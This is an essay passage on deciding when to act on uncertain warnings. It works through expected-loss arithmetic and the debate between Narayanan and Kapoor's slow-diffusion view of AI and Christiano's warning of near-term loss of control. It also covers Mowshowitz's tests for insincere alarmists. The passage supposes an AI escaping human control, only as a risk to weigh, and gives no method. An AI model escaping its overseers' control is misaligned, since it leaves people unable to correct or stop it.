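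Checking a warning takes time, though. Governments that act on early evidence may adopt precautions that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people unprotected. The International AI Safety Report, which is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had its second edition in February 2026, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

When it is unclear whether a warning is real, a cheap partial precaution can be worth taking even if full protection is not. Suppose full protection costs C and prevents the whole loss, while a partial measure costs a twentieth as much and prevents a fifth of the loss. If the loss would be 100 times C, the partial measure is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.25%, and full protection becomes the better choice only above about 1.2%. Someone who thinks the probability is around 0.5% would therefore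 do better with the partial measure than with full protection or none.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly and safety rules hold back the riskiest uses. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, for example by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI. They favor dealing with catastrophes through resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its exact cause. They argue that drastic measures to keep superintelligent AI under control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

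That is a reason to consider the harm a false alarm would do, but it doesn't show that the alarm is false. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. The median outcome for a house is that it never burns down, which is little help in deciding whether to insure it. Resilience is easier to defend, since better computer security and better hospitals would be useful even if their picture of AI is wrong.

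### When partial measures come too late

Some people expect AI to escape control soon and object that there may be no time to strengthen a precaution once the evidence improves. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Resilience also helps little against a loss from which nobody can recover.

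The value of waiting depends on whether a clear sign of danger would arrive in time. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% and the loss ratio is 100. Even if watching for signs adds no loss and never produces a false alarm, waiting has a lower expected loss than acting now only if a real danger would give a usable sign more than 91% of the time. If the probability is 2%, the sign needs to appear only a little over half the time. The option to decide later is therefore worth less to somebody who thinks the danger is likely, unless the signs are very reliable.

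Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but others disagreed. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a disaster by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, so some kind of warning is more likely than not. But it would help only if it came early enough and governments responded to it. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but only after their release.

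If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, there will probably be time to notice problems and respond, but there may not be if Christiano is right. Both sides could agree on how to calculate the expected loss from waiting and still recommend opposite policies.

### Alarmists who learn to pass

Checking warnings also takes attention, which is limited. A reviewer who had time to check only 1,000 of the 10,000 warnings, picked at random, would on average catch fewer than one of the 10 real ones. Somebody therefore has to choose which warnings to examine, and choosing the loudest would encourage people to shout.

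People can also learn to pass a check once it is published. In Alexander's essay about rules that are almost always right, one character is an interviewer who hires whoever went to the best college and has the most experience. In his reply, *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that such a rule may work while few people know about it, but once it is known, it attracts people who have the right credentials and whom nobody else wants to hire.

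People who issue warnings can also collect credentials and draw graphs. If they learned to get half of the false warnings past the check in the first row of the table, screening would still have the lowest expected loss, but only at loss ratios from about 567 to 4,896. Some features are harder to fake than others. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a graph would be, though sincere people can be wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and testing a model on smaller, more common disasters. Both make it harder for a weak argument to pass.

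The queen of the volcanic island could expose the cult without waiting for an eruption. Mowshowitz thinks she should keep track of how often alarms ought to sound and become suspicious when they stop. If an honest volcanologist raises a false alarm on average once every 50 quiet years, the chance of 200 quiet years without one is below 2%. Mowshowitz also suggests secretly dumping something smelly near the volcano to see who reports it. If an honest volcanologist notices nine in ten such tests, the chance of missing two in a row is 1%, while a cultist who consults only the rock will miss both.

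He also suggests having three departments that don't talk to each other, and punishing the third if only two give a warning. Separate departments are a good idea, since independent mistakes are easier to catch. Punishing the department that disagrees is riskier, because it gives each department a reason to guess what the others will say.

### When a simple rule is enough

Mowshowitz also defends some of the people Alexander mocks, such as the port weatherman who never predicts hurricanes. He argues that if other forecasters' warnings mean only a 2% chance of a hurricane, canceling voyages isn't worth it, and the town is better off with someone who tells it not to worry. At 2%, canceling is worthwhile only if the loss ratio is above 50. The merchants and politicians still supported the weatherman after the hurricane, so Mowshowitz infers that the ratio was lower, but their support doesn't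 reflect the views of the sailors who drowned.

His defense of Alexander's doctor, who tells every patient to take two aspirin, is more convincing. He imagines that she sees 160,000 patients in 40 years and misses three deadly cancers, one of them incurable. Testing everyone would save one life for every 80,000 patients. If a life is valued at $6.5 million, the tests would be worth doing only if they cost less than about $81 each, including any harm from needless treatment.

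A simple rule can therefore be enough when checking uses more resources than it saves. Mowshowitz makes an exception for dangers that could kill everyone, such as unsafe AI or an engineered plague, for which he says the calculation looks very different.

Even the people in his ordinary examples don't dismiss every warning. He expects the doctor to react to a giant growth on a patient's nose, and a good security guard to ignore the "no robbers" rock when somebody shouts "Stop! Thief!" These people have a very strict criterion, but strong enough evidence can still meet it.

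A former lifeguard who commented on the essay described a job made up almost entirely of checks that took little effort. Lifeguards looked over the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and the commenter roughly estimated that somebody was drowning on about one look in 100,000. A lifeguard who always assumed nobody was drowning would have been right 99.999% of the time. The lifeguards kept looking, made a few rescues each summer, and had no drownings.
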